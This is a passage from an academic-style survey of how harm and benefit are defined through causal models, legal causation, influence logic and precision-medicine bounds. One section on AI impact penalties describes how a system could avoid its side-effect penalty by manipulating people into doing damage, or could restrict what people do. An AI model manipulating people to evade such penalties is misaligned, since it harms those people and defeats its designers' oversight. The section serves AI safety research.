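If Ben follows Ann's suggestion, the suggestion is a but-for cause of the plant's survival and benefits Cora by 1. If Ben ignores it, B is 0 and the plant dies whatever Ann says, so she has no effect. Likewise, someone who advises Ben to pour bleach on the plant does Cora no harm if he refuses, although the adviser may deserve blame for trying.

Ben might also have watered the plant without the suggestion. If he already had the can in his hand when Ann spoke, B = 1 whatever S is, and she gets no credit. But perhaps he had forgotten the plant, acted because Ann spoke, and would have remembered an hour later if she hadn't. Let R = 1 if he remembers by himself. Then R = not S and B = S or R, so Ben's memory is a backup for the suggestion, just as Ben was a backup for Ann's watering. The suggestion did not benefit Cora by the counterfactual comparison, but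 it is an actual cause. Ben may not know whether he acted on Ann's suggestion or on his own plan.

Advice can also backfire. Suppose Ann wants the plant to die and advises Ben to leave it dry. Ben, who would not otherwise have watered it, distrusts her and waters it out of spite. If S = 1 now stands for the bad advice, the equations are again B = S and L = B, and Ann benefits Cora by 1. The model includes neither Ann's aim nor the content of her advice.

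| | Benefit by counterfactual comparison | Benefit if the suggestion must be an actual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ben follows the suggestion | 1 | 1 |
| Ben ignores it | 0 | 0 |
| Ben was already going to water | 0 | 0 |
| Ben would have remembered later | 0 | 1 |
| Ben does the opposite of what Ann advises | 1 | 1 |

In an example the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer discussed in 2000, a major and a sergeant shout "Charge!" at the same moment, and a corporal charges. Soldiers obey the senior officer, so it seems the corporal charged because of the major's order and the sergeant's made no difference. Schaffer called this trumping. Suppose the corporal is wounded in the charge, and each officer could only have ordered it or kept silent. The corporal charges if either gives the order, so the equation has the same form as the snipers', and each order is only part of a cause.

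The difference in rank matters once the officers can also order a retreat. The corporal then does what the major orders, and follows the sergeant only if the major is silent. If the major had ordered a retreat, the corporal would have retreated whatever the sergeant shouted, so the major's ordering a charge rather than a retreat was a but-for cause of the wound. Changing the sergeant's order would have made no difference. If we compare the major's order with silence instead, the order is still only part of a cause, unless the model has another variable for whether the sergeant's order took effect. That variable would play the same role as the one for whether the cannonball killed Batman.

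None of these verdicts depends on Ben and the corporal being people who make choices. When Ben follows the suggestion, substituting his equation into the plant's gives L = S, the same equation as for a plant that Ann waters herself with nobody else around. Under Halpern's definition, holding other people's choices fixed can turn an act into a cause, as when Ann waters while Ben stands by. But it can never stop a but-for cause from being a cause, because the definition also allows holding nothing fixed.

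### Leaving out the route through another person

Richens and colleagues offer a way to separate direct effects from those that pass through somebody else. In their path-specific version of harm, the person asking the question chooses a set g of arrows in the causal model. To find the alternative outcome, we replace the action with the default and let the change travel only along the arrows in g. Along every other arrow, a variable responds as if its cause still had its actual value. If P_g(y\* | a, y) is the probability that the outcome would then have been y\*, the harm is:

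h_g(a, y) = Σ P_g(y\* | a, y) × max(0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y))

This is the formula for ordinary, or total, harm with a different probability in it, and reversing the subtraction gives the path-specific benefit.

In their main example, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs. If she had not, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. Let A and E be 1 if Alice and Eve rob him, and C be 1 if he keeps the clubs:

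- E = not A
- C = not (A or E)

Bob's utility is C, which is 1 if he keeps his clubs, and the default is that Alice does not rob him (A = 0). If we set A to 0 and let this affect every downstream variable, Eve robs Bob instead (E = 1) and he still loses the clubs, so the total harm is 0. If we instead set A to 0 but remove the arrow from Alice to Eve, Eve responds as if Alice had robbed him, so E stays at 0, C becomes 1, and the direct harm is 1.

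The two measures give opposite results for Ann. When she waters the plant with Ben standing by, the total benefit is 0 and the direct benefit is 1. When she asks Ben to water it, the total benefit is 1 and the direct benefit is 0, because her words affect the plant only through him. Anyone who finds it absurd to give Ann more credit for asking than for watering can therefore use direct benefit.

Sometimes the other person's response should be left out when measuring an action's effect. Richens and colleagues mention a badly designed drug trial in which untreated patients receive extra care. Suppose that 70% of treated patients recover, compared with 65% of untreated patients who get the extra care and 50% of those who do not. The total effect of assigning someone to the treatment is 5 percentage points. The direct effect, which excludes the carers' response, is 20 points, and a doctor deciding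 whether to prescribe the drug needs this second figure.

Choosing the route is harder in another pair of cases with identical equations. In the first, Bob has $2. Alice, a thief, sees that a better thief, Eve, is about to take both dollars. Alice steals $1 first, and Eve then gives up. In the second, Eve has captured Bob and is going to torture him to death. Alice cannot stop her, so she shoots Bob from a distance, and he dies painlessly. In both cases Bob's utility is 1. It would have been 0 if Alice had done nothing, and 2 if Alice had done nothing and Eve had left him alone. The total harm is therefore 0 and the direct harm is 1.

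Richens and colleagues think that direct harm is relevant to the theft and total harm to the shot. They justify using total harm for the shot by Alice's motive, since she fired only because of what Eve would otherwise have done. But motives are supposed to matter for blame, not for effects. If a stray bullet had killed Bob at the same moment, he would still have escaped the torture. Richens and colleagues accept that there is no unambiguous answer to whether Alice harmed Bob, because the shot did direct harm but no total harm.

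Beckers and colleagues object to choosing on moral grounds what to hold fixed. They argue that when a natural event causes harm, there is often no morally preferable set of facts to hold fixed, and that if several choices were allowed, one would have to find a way to combine the different amounts of harm. Richens and colleagues reply that statisticians also choose the routes when they measure path-specific effects, and nobody expects the definition of such an effect to specify which routes to choose. This is true, but unlike statisticians, people who say that Alice harmed Bob rarely report which routes they chose.

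### The gift that costs Bob his cheque

In one case, Bob expects a government cheque for $100, but Alice puts $100 into his bank account, which disqualifies him from receiving the cheque. He ends up with the same amount as he would have had otherwise. In a second case, Alice and Eve both want to lift Bob out of poverty. Alice gives him $100, and if she had not, Eve would have. Both cases have the same equations as the example in which Ann waters and Ben stands by, yet most people would say that Alice benefited Bob only in the second case.

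Richens and colleagues can get this result by counting the route through the government and leaving out the route through Eve. Alice's transfer then has a benefit of $0 in the government case and $100 in the Eve case. Beckers and colleagues reach the same verdicts by changing the default. In both cases Alice caused Bob to have $100 rather than nothing. If Bob is entitled to a cheque, his default is $100, so the transfer only brings him up to it. Otherwise his default is $0, and Alice benefits him by $100.

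The two methods agree if Alice changes the amount. If she gives $150 and Bob loses his cheque, both methods find a benefit of $50, and if she gives $60, both find a harm of $40. But suppose that, because of a clerical error, the government was never going to send the cheque. Bob would have had nothing without Alice, so her transfer has a total benefit of $100. With a default of $100 it still has no benefit, because Bob has only what he was entitled to expect. The default measures what others owe Bob, so it misses how much better off Alice's gift makes him.

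In both methods, somebody has to decide that a government program differs from a generous friend. The equations do not distinguish the two, and both involve human decisions, since officials run the program.

### When the other agents keep deciding

A suggestion may set off a long series of decisions. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) use a multi-agent Markov decision process. At each step, every agent chooses an action based on the current state, and the state and actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. They rewrite this model as a structural causal model so that they can ask how much of an action's effect passes through a particular agent.

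In one example, an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and a clinician can override each recommendation. Suppose the patient dies but would have lived if the AI had recommended a different treatment at an early step. This does not show that the other treatment was better, because it might have been so bad that the clinician would have overridden it and chosen a good one.

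When there is only one decision, a path-specific effect can isolate the effect that passes through the clinician's choice. We let the clinician respond to the new recommendation but leave everything else as if the AI had made the old one. This method fails over several steps. For example, a clinician might ignore the recommendations and take over whenever the patient is in critical condition. If the new recommendation cannot affect the patient directly, his condition stays the same, so the clinician does nothing differently and the effect through her is always 0. In reality, the new treatment could have changed his condition and therefore whether she took over. If we instead let the treatment affect his condition, the measure can be positive even for a clinician who never overrides anything.

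Triantafyllou and colleagues solve this by comparing three courses of events:

- In the actual case, the AI makes its original recommendation and the patient dies.
- In the altered case, it makes the new recommendation, and everyone then responds as they naturally would.
- In the mixed case, it makes the original recommendation. At every later step the clinician does what she did in the altered case, and the AI does what it did in the actual case.

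The effect through the clinician is the probability that the patient survives in the mixed case minus his survival in the actual case, which is 0. A path-specific effect cannot express this because it uses only two courses of events. However, the mixed case can be very artificial. In it, the clinician carries out decisions she made for a patient whose condition was developing differently, and she might not have made them for this one.

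They tested the measure in a simulation of up to 20 rounds with eight possible treatments. They varied how far the clinician trusted the AI and collected 100 failed treatments at each level of trust. In these, they found 9,197 single changes that would have raised the patient's chance of survival by at least 80 percentage points. Even at a fairly high trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the changes to the AI's recommendations had an effect of more than 75 points through the clinician alone. The average effect through the clinician fell as her trust rose, and reached 0 when she accepted every recommendation. The path-specific measure was still positive at that point, although she no longer made any decisions of her own.

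This is good evidence that the new measure tracks who is deciding, at least in a simulation where the researchers set the level of trust themselves. The measure depends on an assumption about how chance carries over from one course of events to another. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that the same construction could measure the harm an action does through a chosen set of agents.

### Dividing the effect

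Effects along different routes do not always add up to the whole. Suppose the agent did a and the others later did n, while after a different action a′ they would have done n′. Let Y(a, n) be the outcome that follows from a and n. In Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, the total effect has two parts that do add up. When chance plays no role, they are:

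Y(a′, n′) − Y(a, n) = [Y(a, n′) − Y(a, n)] + [Y(a′, n′) − Y(a, n′)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the others' later actions while keeping the original action the same. The second is the effect of changing the original action once the others' later actions have changed.

When the action is Ann's suggestion, Cora would be worse off by 1 without it, and the whole loss is in the first bracket because it passes through Ben. When Ann waters the plant while Ben stands by, both brackets are 0. The second bracket holds Ben at what he would have done if Ann hadn't watered the plant, which is to water it himself, so Ann's watering makes no difference. Her direct benefit of 1 appears only if we hold Ben at what he actually did. The two brackets therefore add up to the total effect, but the formula still gives Ann no credit for watering the plant.

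In one simulated sepsis case, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the patient died. If she had chosen drugs that raise blood pressure instead, he would have had an 82% chance of survival. Of that effect, 45.6% came from what she and the AI would later have done differently, and 54.4% from the change in the patient's condition.

Triantafyllou and colleagues then use the Shapley value to divide the agents' part of the effect between the clinician and the AI, because the effects measured through each agent separately may not match their joint effect. Across 8,728 changes in 600 failed treatments, the separate effects differed from the joint effect by as much as 95%. In the example, the AI's later responses account for more than the clinician's. They suggest that if nobody could expect the clinician to foresee how the AI would respond, she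 should bear only 73.5% of the blame for her choice at step 10. The AI's responses account for the other 26.5%.

In another of their experiments, a language model acts as a planner and tells two robots in a simulated grid which objects to fetch and where to take them. The researchers made one robot pick up a green object instead of the pink one it was supposed to fetch, and the planner responded by sending it to a different destination. Yet the planner's share of the effect was 0, and the robot's share was all of the effect attributed to the agents. The planner cannot move anything itself, so its new order has no effect if the robot's movements stay as they were, and adds no further effect if they change.

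The same thing happens if a friend prompts Ann to make her suggestion. Without the friend, Ann would have said nothing, Ben would not have watered the plant, and it would have died. If only Ann's words change and Ben still waters, the plant lives, but if only Ben's action changes, it dies. Ben therefore gets the entire share of the effect and Ann gets none. This is a sensible way to find the last decision that mattered, but a poor way to assess a general who orders soldiers to shoot, because the general would also get no share.

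### Influencing a rational choice

In a logic of "seeing to it that", one agent cannot see to it that another sees to something at the same moment. Acting earlier does not make this possible either. If Ann's suggestion guarantees that Ben will water the plant, then it is already settled when he acts that the plant will get water, so he does not see to it that it does. Lorini and Sartor (2014) prove this for any two agents and any result in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*.

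Their solution is to mark some of each agent's options as rational, meaning only that they fit the agent's own preferences. One agent influences another to bring about a result if her choice guarantees that he will see to the result if he then chooses rationally. He is still free to choose something else. This follows the philosopher G. E. Moore's view that a person acts freely if he would have acted differently had he chosen to, even if something outside him determined his choice.

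Suppose two people choose in turn from an apple, a banana and a pear. The second person likes apples best, then bananas, then pears. If the first person eats the apple, the second can still eat either of the other fruits, but his only rational choice is the banana. The first person has therefore influenced him to eat it. People can influence each other in this way without speaking, by adding or removing options or by attaching rewards and punishments to them.

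Lorini and Sartor also define strong influence, which excludes cases where the other agent's rational choice was bound to produce the result whatever the first agent did. If Ben would have preferred to water the plant whatever Ann did, she influences him but does not strongly influence him. If he waters it out of spite after she advises against it, she strongly influences him to water it. The major strongly influences the corporal to charge. If the major could have ordered a retreat, the sergeant does not influence the corporal at all, because the sergeant's order does not guarantee that the corporal will charge.

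However, influence is a property of Ann's choice, not of what follows. If watering the plant is the rational response to her suggestion but Ben irrationally stays in bed, she has still influenced him to water it, even though the plant dies. A definition of benefit based on influence would have to add that Ben chose rationally. Requiring a guarantee is also very strict for ordinary advice, which usually makes an act more likely without making every other choice irrational. Finally, the logic takes the set of rational choices as given, and Lorini and Sartor acknowledge that it does not connect these choices with what the agent wants to happen.

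The logic has an advantage over a causal model because it distinguishes influencing a person from operating a device. Ann can see to it that a garden sprinkler runs, but she can only influence what Ben does. In *Influence and Responsibility*, Lorini and Sartor (2015) use this difference to define a separate kind of responsibility for causing somebody else to break a rule, which they see as the core of how the law treats accomplices.

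### When a free act breaks the chain

Lawyers have drawn a similar line for much longer. In the classic account, *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person normally breaks the causal chain between the first person's act and the result. In their example, someone throws a lighted cigarette into the bracken by a road. Just as the flames are dying out, a second person pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. The second person caused the forest fire, not the first. If a breeze had revived the flames instead, the first person would have caused the fire.

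Both acts are but-for causes, so the rule adds a distinction that the equations lack. In a causal model, the rule leaves out every path that passes through another person's free and informed choice, so Ann gets no causal credit when Ben follows her suggestion. The rule does not apply if Ben acts under a threat or because of a mistake, or if he is a small child. If Ann hands him weedkiller for the plant and tells him it is water, his choice to pour it is not informed, so the plant's death counts as an effect of her act.

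The House of Lords applied the rule in *R v Kennedy* (2007). Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The court overturned Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the man was an adult who had freely chosen to inject himself and knew what he was doing.

If the rule applied to everyone, a gang leader who pays a willing killer would not cause the victim's death. Hart and Honoré treated persuading, ordering and paying someone to act as a separate relation, in which one person gives another a reason to act and the law can hold both responsible. But the rule is awkward for a definition of harm. If harm requires causation in this sense, the leader did not harm the victim, because he did nothing else to him. The definition would need a second notion, harm through another person, that matters just as much.

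The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected to the rule itself, arguing that one person can cause another's act without making it involuntary. Anyone who knows Ben well can predict that he will water the plant when asked, about as reliably as they can predict that a sprinkler will run when someone opens the tap. It is then hard to see why Ben's choice should interrupt causation rather than make him responsible too.

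Courts have not followed the rule consistently either. In 1998, the House of Lords upheld the Empress Car Company's conviction for causing pollution after an unknown person opened the tap on its diesel tank and the oil ran into a river. The tap had no lock, and the judges regarded vandalism as an ordinary fact of life that the company should have guarded against. In *Kennedy* the same court confined that reasoning to pollution cases. Whether an act breaks the chain of causation in law thus depends partly on what courts expect people to prevent, and a similar expectation separates the government cheque from Eve's generosity.

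A choice can also be more or less free and informed, but it either breaks the causal chain or does not. A soldier can refuse an order, but he risks punishment. A patient can reject his doctor's advice, but he may understand very little of what she knows. A rule with a sharp boundary will treat some nearly identical cases in opposite ways.

### Penalizing an AI system for its side effects

Designers of AI systems have faced the same choice in work on impact measures, which are penalties meant to stop a system from changing more than its task requires. For example, a system told to keep a cauldron full should not make vast changes to the world to ensure that it stays full. The penalty needs a rule for deciding which changes are the system's own. In an online exchange, AI safety researchers found that the system gets a bad incentive whether the rule counts other people's reactions or leaves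 them out.

If the penalty covers every change, whoever makes it, the system has a reason to restrict what people do, since their acts will count against it. This is called clinginess. Comparing events with what would have happened if the system had done nothing removes only part of the problem, because people's reactions to what the system does still count as its effects.

One remedy is to compare the system's action with a case where it does nothing but people behave as if they had seen it act. Their reactions then occur in both cases and cancel out. This fails if the system pushes a vase within a person's reach and the person decides to break it. When the system does nothing, the person still wants to break the vase but cannot reach it, so the system is penalized for the person's decision. A more elaborate version considers each action in the system's plan separately. It compares what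 happens if the system stops just before the action with what happens if it stops just after, and penalizes only differences that also occur when the system carries out the whole plan. A system that knocks a vase off a table and then catches it is therefore not penalized.

The designer of this version thought that it solved clinginess, but saw that it also gives the system an incentive to manipulate people. The system isn't penalized for what people decide to do, so it can avoid the penalty by getting them to do the damage. If its goal is for Cora's plant to die, it can persuade Ben not to water the plant.

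Another researcher doubted that counting people's reactions would lead a system to immobilize them, because immobilizing people is itself a very large effect. He or she suggested that such a penalty might just lead the system to avoid undue influence. The designer replied that he did not know how to count stopping people from acting as an effect without giving the system a strong incentive to undo the results of its own work. The researcher also pointed out that effects can be delayed. If the system puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will later smash it, a comparison that starts afresh at each step may treat the damage as something that was going to happen anyway. Influence on people is often delayed in the same way. The designer proposed continuing each comparison to the end, so that the damage counts once, at the step that caused it.

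That does not help separate influence from manipulation. A system could force a person at gunpoint to break a vase, or it could do something harmless after which the person happens to break one. In both cases the person's act depends on the system's. The designer found no way to distinguish them without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable, though he suspected that a solution might use something like the Shapley value. Hart and Honoré would have distinguished them on the grounds that a person with a gun to his head does not act freely. But that is also a judgment about acceptable influence, and someone would have to make it before a machine could apply the rule.

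## Individual counterfactuals that data cannot settle

Each example so far has come with equations that determine what would have happened otherwise. But a doctor has only records of how patients fared, and no record shows the same patient both with and without a treatment. Dawid and Senn (2023) point out in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* that even after a treated patient recovers, nobody can observe whether he would have recovered untreated. The share of people whom a treatment harms is therefore uncertain even after a perfect trial.

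### What a trial leaves open

Suppose a randomized trial finds that 50% of patients recover without a treatment and 80% recover with it. Let a be the share of patients who would recover either way, b the share whom the treatment saves, h the share whom it kills, and n the share who would die either way. The trial tells us that:

- a + b = 0.8
- a + h = 0.5
- a + b + h + n = 1

Three equations cannot fix four unknowns. Subtracting the second from the first gives b − h = 0.3, so we know by how much benefit exceeds harm but not how large either is. The share harmed cannot be less than 0, and it cannot be more than 0.2, because only 20% of patients die with the treatment. Everything in between fits the trial equally well:

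| | Recover either way | Saved | Killed | Die either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible harm | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| An intermediate case | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Most possible harm | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0% |

The top two rows show the treatments that Richens and colleagues compared. The researchers could say that one harmed nobody and the other harmed 10% of patients only because they had specified how each treatment worked.

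In general, if p₁ is the recovery rate with treatment and p₀ the rate without it, the limits are:

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ h ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

A larger trial would measure p₀ and p₁ more precisely, but it would not narrow this range.

Sometimes a doctor can decide without knowing h. If her aversion to harm is λ, she treats when b > (1 + λ)h, which here means h < 0.3/λ. With λ = 1 the threshold is 0.3, so she can treat, since h is at most 0.2. With λ = 10 the threshold is 0.03, and she cannot determine from the trial whether h is below it.

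### What patients' own choices reveal

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, narrow the range by combining a trial with a survey of patients who chose their own treatment. They use the possible connection between patients' choices and how ill they are, which is why statisticians usually distrust such surveys.

In the simplest example, 10% of patients die in a trial whether they get the drug or a placebo. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. A survey then finds that when patients choose for themselves whether to take the drug, everyone survives. The drug must affect some people, because if it did nothing, a tenth of patients would die whatever they chose.

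Their main example is a drug that gives the same results for men and women in a trial. About 49% of each sex survive with the drug and 21% without it, which is consistent with the drug harming anywhere from 0 to 21% of them. In a survey, 70% of each sex take the drug. Among men, 70% of those who take it survive, as do 70% of those who avoid it. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who avoid it.

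For men, these figures are enough to settle the question. The men who took the drug and survived make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of all men, which is also the share who would survive if every man took it. So all the men who avoided the drug would have died if they had taken it. The drug would therefore have killed the 70% of them who survived without it, who make up 21% of all men.

The drug would have killed no women. Those who avoided it and survived make up 21% of all women, which is exactly the share who would survive if no woman took it. Every woman who took the drug would therefore have died without it, so it could not have made her worse off. Similar arithmetic shows that every woman who avoided the drug would have survived with it.

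Mueller and Pearl chose these numbers to give exact answers. They imply that every man whom the drug would kill avoided it. A less extreme survey only narrows the range of possible answers. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) gives an example with the same trial results, but in which 40% of those who take the drug survive, as do 47% of those who avoid it. Comparing these figures with the trial shows that only 10% of the takers would have survived without the drug, so the takers it harms make up at most 7% of the population. Of the avoiders, 30% would have died with the drug, which adds at most 9%. The largest possible share harmed therefore falls from 21% to 16%.

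This method assumes that the trial and the survey cover the same population, and that a person who chooses a drug fares just as he would if a trial assigned it to him. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that clinicians rarely rely on this assumption. Trials recruit patients by strict health criteria, and taking part in one creates hopes and fears that can affect the result.

### Assumptions in place of data

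The simplest way to get an exact figure is to assume monotonicity, meaning that the treatment harms nobody. Then h = 0 and the share who benefit equals the difference in recovery rates. Data can refute this assumption. If a drug harms nobody, survival when people choose for themselves cannot be higher than when everyone takes it. In the survey 70% of men survived, compared with 49% in the trial, so the drug must harm some men. But data can pass this test even if the drug harms some people, and assuming monotonicity presupposes the answer when the question is how many people the drug harms.

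The assumption is also implicit in a common statistic, the number of patients a doctor must treat to prevent one death. Researchers usually calculate it by dividing 1 by the difference in survival rates, which gives about 3.6 for the men. That difference is the share of patients the drug saves minus the share it kills. Mueller and Pearl argue that researchers should instead divide 1 by the share the drug saves, which gives about 2.

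A weaker assumption is that patients who do better than average without treatment also tend to do better with it, since healthier people have an advantage either way. In the case with recovery rates of 50% and 80%, this halves the largest possible share harmed. If the two outcomes were independent, the share would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, and a positive correlation makes it smaller. The assumption is plausible for many diseases, but Sawant and Stensrud object that no experiment could test it, because nobody can observe both outcomes in the same patient.

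Watson and Beckers drop the idea that each patient's outcome is fixed in advance. In their models, a patient has some chance of recovery with the treatment and some chance without it, even once all the hidden causes are known. They can then assume that the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of recovery, without assuming that it never harms anyone. The table shows how the range narrows in their example, and how averse to harm a doctor can be while still being sure that she should treat.

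| What the doctor knows or assumes | Largest possible share harmed | Treatment justified for λ up to |
|---|---|---|
| Trial only | 21% | 1.33 |
| Trial and survey | 16% | 1.75 |
| Also, treatment never lowers anyone's chance | 11.5% | 2.44 |
| Also, treatment harms nobody | 0% | any value |

For a doctor with λ = 2, the assumption about chances settles a decision that the data leave open.

In these models, however, some of the harm is bad luck. Suppose a treatment raises every patient's chance of recovery from 50% to 60%, and the outcomes with and without it are independent. Then 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of patients count as harmed, because they would have recovered without the treatment but die with it. A treatment that leaves everyone's chance at 50% counts as harming 25%. Watson and Beckers therefore suggest using a lower λ in such models. This makes the rule less cautious, but still counts 20%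 of patients as harmed by the first treatment, even though it improves everyone's chances.

### The dispute in precision medicine

Precision medicine tries to fit treatments to individual patients, and its theorists disagree about whether the share harmed should affect decisions. Mueller and Pearl think it should. They do not state an exact rule, but their critics read them as recommending treatment when b is greater than (1 + λ)h. Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided" and would treat whenever similar patients do better on average with the treatment.

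The two sides use different notions of harm. Sawant and Stensrud define both by comparing a new treatment with the current standard of care:

- A treatment does counterfactual harm if some patients would have a worse outcome with it than with the standard treatment.
- It does interventionist harm if the average utility of patients is lower with it than with the standard treatment.

Interventionist harm always involves counterfactual harm, since an average cannot fall unless someone's outcome gets worse. But counterfactual harm can occur without interventionist harm. The drug in Mueller and Pearl's example does counterfactual harm to 21% of men but no interventionist harm to men as a group, because it raises their survival rate from 21% to 49%. A trial is enough to measure interventionist harm, but counterfactual harm depends on each person's outcomes both with and without the treatment, which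 cannot be observed together.

For women, both sides recommend the drug. For men, a doctor with λ = 2 would withhold it, since 0.49 is less than 3 × 0.21. Out of every 1,000 men, 210 would then survive instead of 490. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) point out in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* that when the outcome is death, a policy based on counterfactual harm will usually let more people die. This is a strong objection to using the rule for a whole population. Anyone who accepts the rule has to believe that a death caused by the drug is worse than one it would have prevented.

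Mueller and Pearl reply that the difference can matter to a patient. Suppose a drug relieves pain, and a trial finds that 10% of patients die whether or not they take it. If the drug affects no one's survival, everyone should be happy to take it. If it saves 10% of patients and kills another 10%, Mueller and Pearl expect people without urgent need of pain relief to be too frightened to take it. But such a patient has a 90% chance of surviving either way, so he has a reason to refuse the drug only if he minds dying from it more than dying from the disease.

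A better argument comes from research. If a drug kills 21% of men, researchers have reason to look for a marker that identifies those men. A doctor who could spare them the drug would raise men's survival to 70%. Researchers who saw only the average gain of 28 points from a trial would have no sign of this possibility.

In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the two kinds of analysis always agree about whether data can establish harm. If a drug lowers average survival either among the people who would choose it or among those who would avoid it, a trial and a survey together prove that it harms someone; otherwise, they do not.

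Men who avoid the drug are such a group, since taking it would reduce their survival from 70% to 0. A doctor who uses only averages, but calculates them separately for men who want the drug and men who do not, would give it only to those who want it. Survival would then be 70%, the figure that Mueller and Pearl hoped to reach by finding a marker, and in their example the patient's choice is that marker. The two sides still disagree when a doctor cannot tell such groups apart and gives extra weight to harm.

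### Three treatments for tuberculosis

With more than two possible outcomes, the two notions can conflict even when harm gets no extra weight. In Sawant and Stensrud's example, a doctor choosing among three treatments for latent tuberculosis can be led from one to the next and back to the first. The six outcomes, from worst to best, are death, tuberculosis that even strong antibiotics cannot treat, tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them.

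Trials measure only how common each outcome is, so they again give only a range for the share of patients harmed. Between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients do worse with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and between 1/3 and 1/2 do worse with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But between 2/3 and 5/6 do worse with weak antibiotics than with no treatment.

The interventionist ranking depends on the utilities. Sawant and Stensrud try three scales, each listing the outcomes from worst to best. The table gives the average utility of each treatment.

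| Utilities of the six outcomes | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

On the middle scale, weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would. They are still better on average, because the gains of the few who escape death or are cured outweigh the many small losses. Choosing the option that harms the fewest people would therefore mean choosing no treatment, despite its worse average outcome.

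Ranking treatments by averages never produces a cycle, which is the main advantage Sawant and Stensrud claim for it. But the bottom row reverses the order of the middle one, and they note that suitable utilities can produce any order of the three treatments. Their approach removes the need to know individual counterfactuals, but people still have to agree on how bad each outcome is.

### A richer notion needs more data

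In the 2026 version of their paper, Beckers and colleagues argue that the dispute repeats, in simplified form, issues they had already discussed. Mueller and Pearl use the but-for test and take no treatment as the default action, so the objections to Richens and colleagues apply to them too. Dawid and Senn's rule is the special case with λ = 0, and has the known limitations of maximizing expected utility. Beckers and colleagues add that both sides consider harm to one patient at a time, while health policy affects groups and can distribute harm unfairly.

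These criticisms are reasonable, but a definition based on actual causation requires even more information that data cannot supply. By that definition, treatment 1 in the earlier example harmed the 16% of patients who died with it and would have lived with treatment 2. That figure depends on the assumption that resistance to one treatment is independent of allergy to the other. Trials would show only that each treatment has a recovery rate of 80%, which is consistent with any figure from 0 to 20%. The definition also counts a patient as harmed if the treatment killed him before the disease could. A doctor would have to know how each patient died to identify these cases.

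### Bounds on direct and indirect harm

Statisticians have extended the bounds to outcomes measured on a scale. Suppose 40% of people would score below some level with a policy and 25% without it. The policy must then harm at least 15% of people by moving them from above that level to below it. If the policy instead reduces the share of people below some level by 30 percentage points, at least 30% of people gain and at most 70% can lose. Calculating these limits within groups of similar people, then averaging across the groups, gives a narrower range.

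*Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to harm along particular causal routes. It shows that the share of people harmed overall can differ from the share harmed along each route. Suppose the direct route harms half of the population and the indirect route benefits them by the same amount, while the reverse is true for the other half. Nobody is worse off overall, but each route harms half of the people.

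They then analyzed Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that gave poor families housing vouchers to help them move to less poor neighborhoods. Earlier studies had found that the vouchers improved adults' mental health on average. Yan and colleagues estimated how many adults had worse mental health because of the offer of a voucher:

| Route | Estimated share harmed | Range allowing for sampling error |
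|---|---|---|
| Through neighborhood poverty | 4–94% | 0–97% |
| By any other route | 32–46% | 27–54% |
| Overall | 34–48% | 31–52% |

If the estimates are right, the program harmed about a third of adults or more, even though its average effect was favorable. The overall figure is better supported than the others because the experimenters assigned the vouchers at random. They did not assign neighborhoods, so the figures for each route also require that no unmeasured factor affected both where a family lived and how its adults felt. All three figures count any worsening as harm, however slight. The data provide almost no information about harm through neighborhood poverty, the route that the program was designed to change.

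### Learning a policy that limits harm

Some decision rules need a single number for the share harmed, not a range. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get a single number by assuming a correlation. Reinforcement learning normally looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the total outcome over time. Their method subtracts a penalty at each step, proportional to the chance that the chosen action gives a worse immediate outcome than a reference action would.

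An example with four patients, who can have surgery or medication at each of two stages, illustrates the trade-off between total outcome and harm rate. Surgery at both stages gives the best total outcome, 30, but is worse than medication in half of the cases. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and halves the harm rate to a quarter.

To estimate the harm rate from data, they assume that the outcomes of the two actions, Y and Y′, follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If the means are r and r′ and the standard deviations are s and s′, the harm rate is:

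Φ((r′ − r) / √(s² + s′² − 2ρss′))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the action is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1, the harm rate is 31% when ρ is −1, 24% when ρ is 0, and 16% when ρ is 0.5, and it approaches 0 as ρ approaches 1. Data on the separate outcomes cannot show which of these rates is right.

Li and colleagues tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each followed for 60 months. A policy that ignored harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 26.8%. Penalizing harm by various amounts lowered the harm rate to between 6.5% and 13%, and the average outcome to between 4.90 and 5.70. Every version did better on both measures than the recorded treatment, which had an average outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38.3%.

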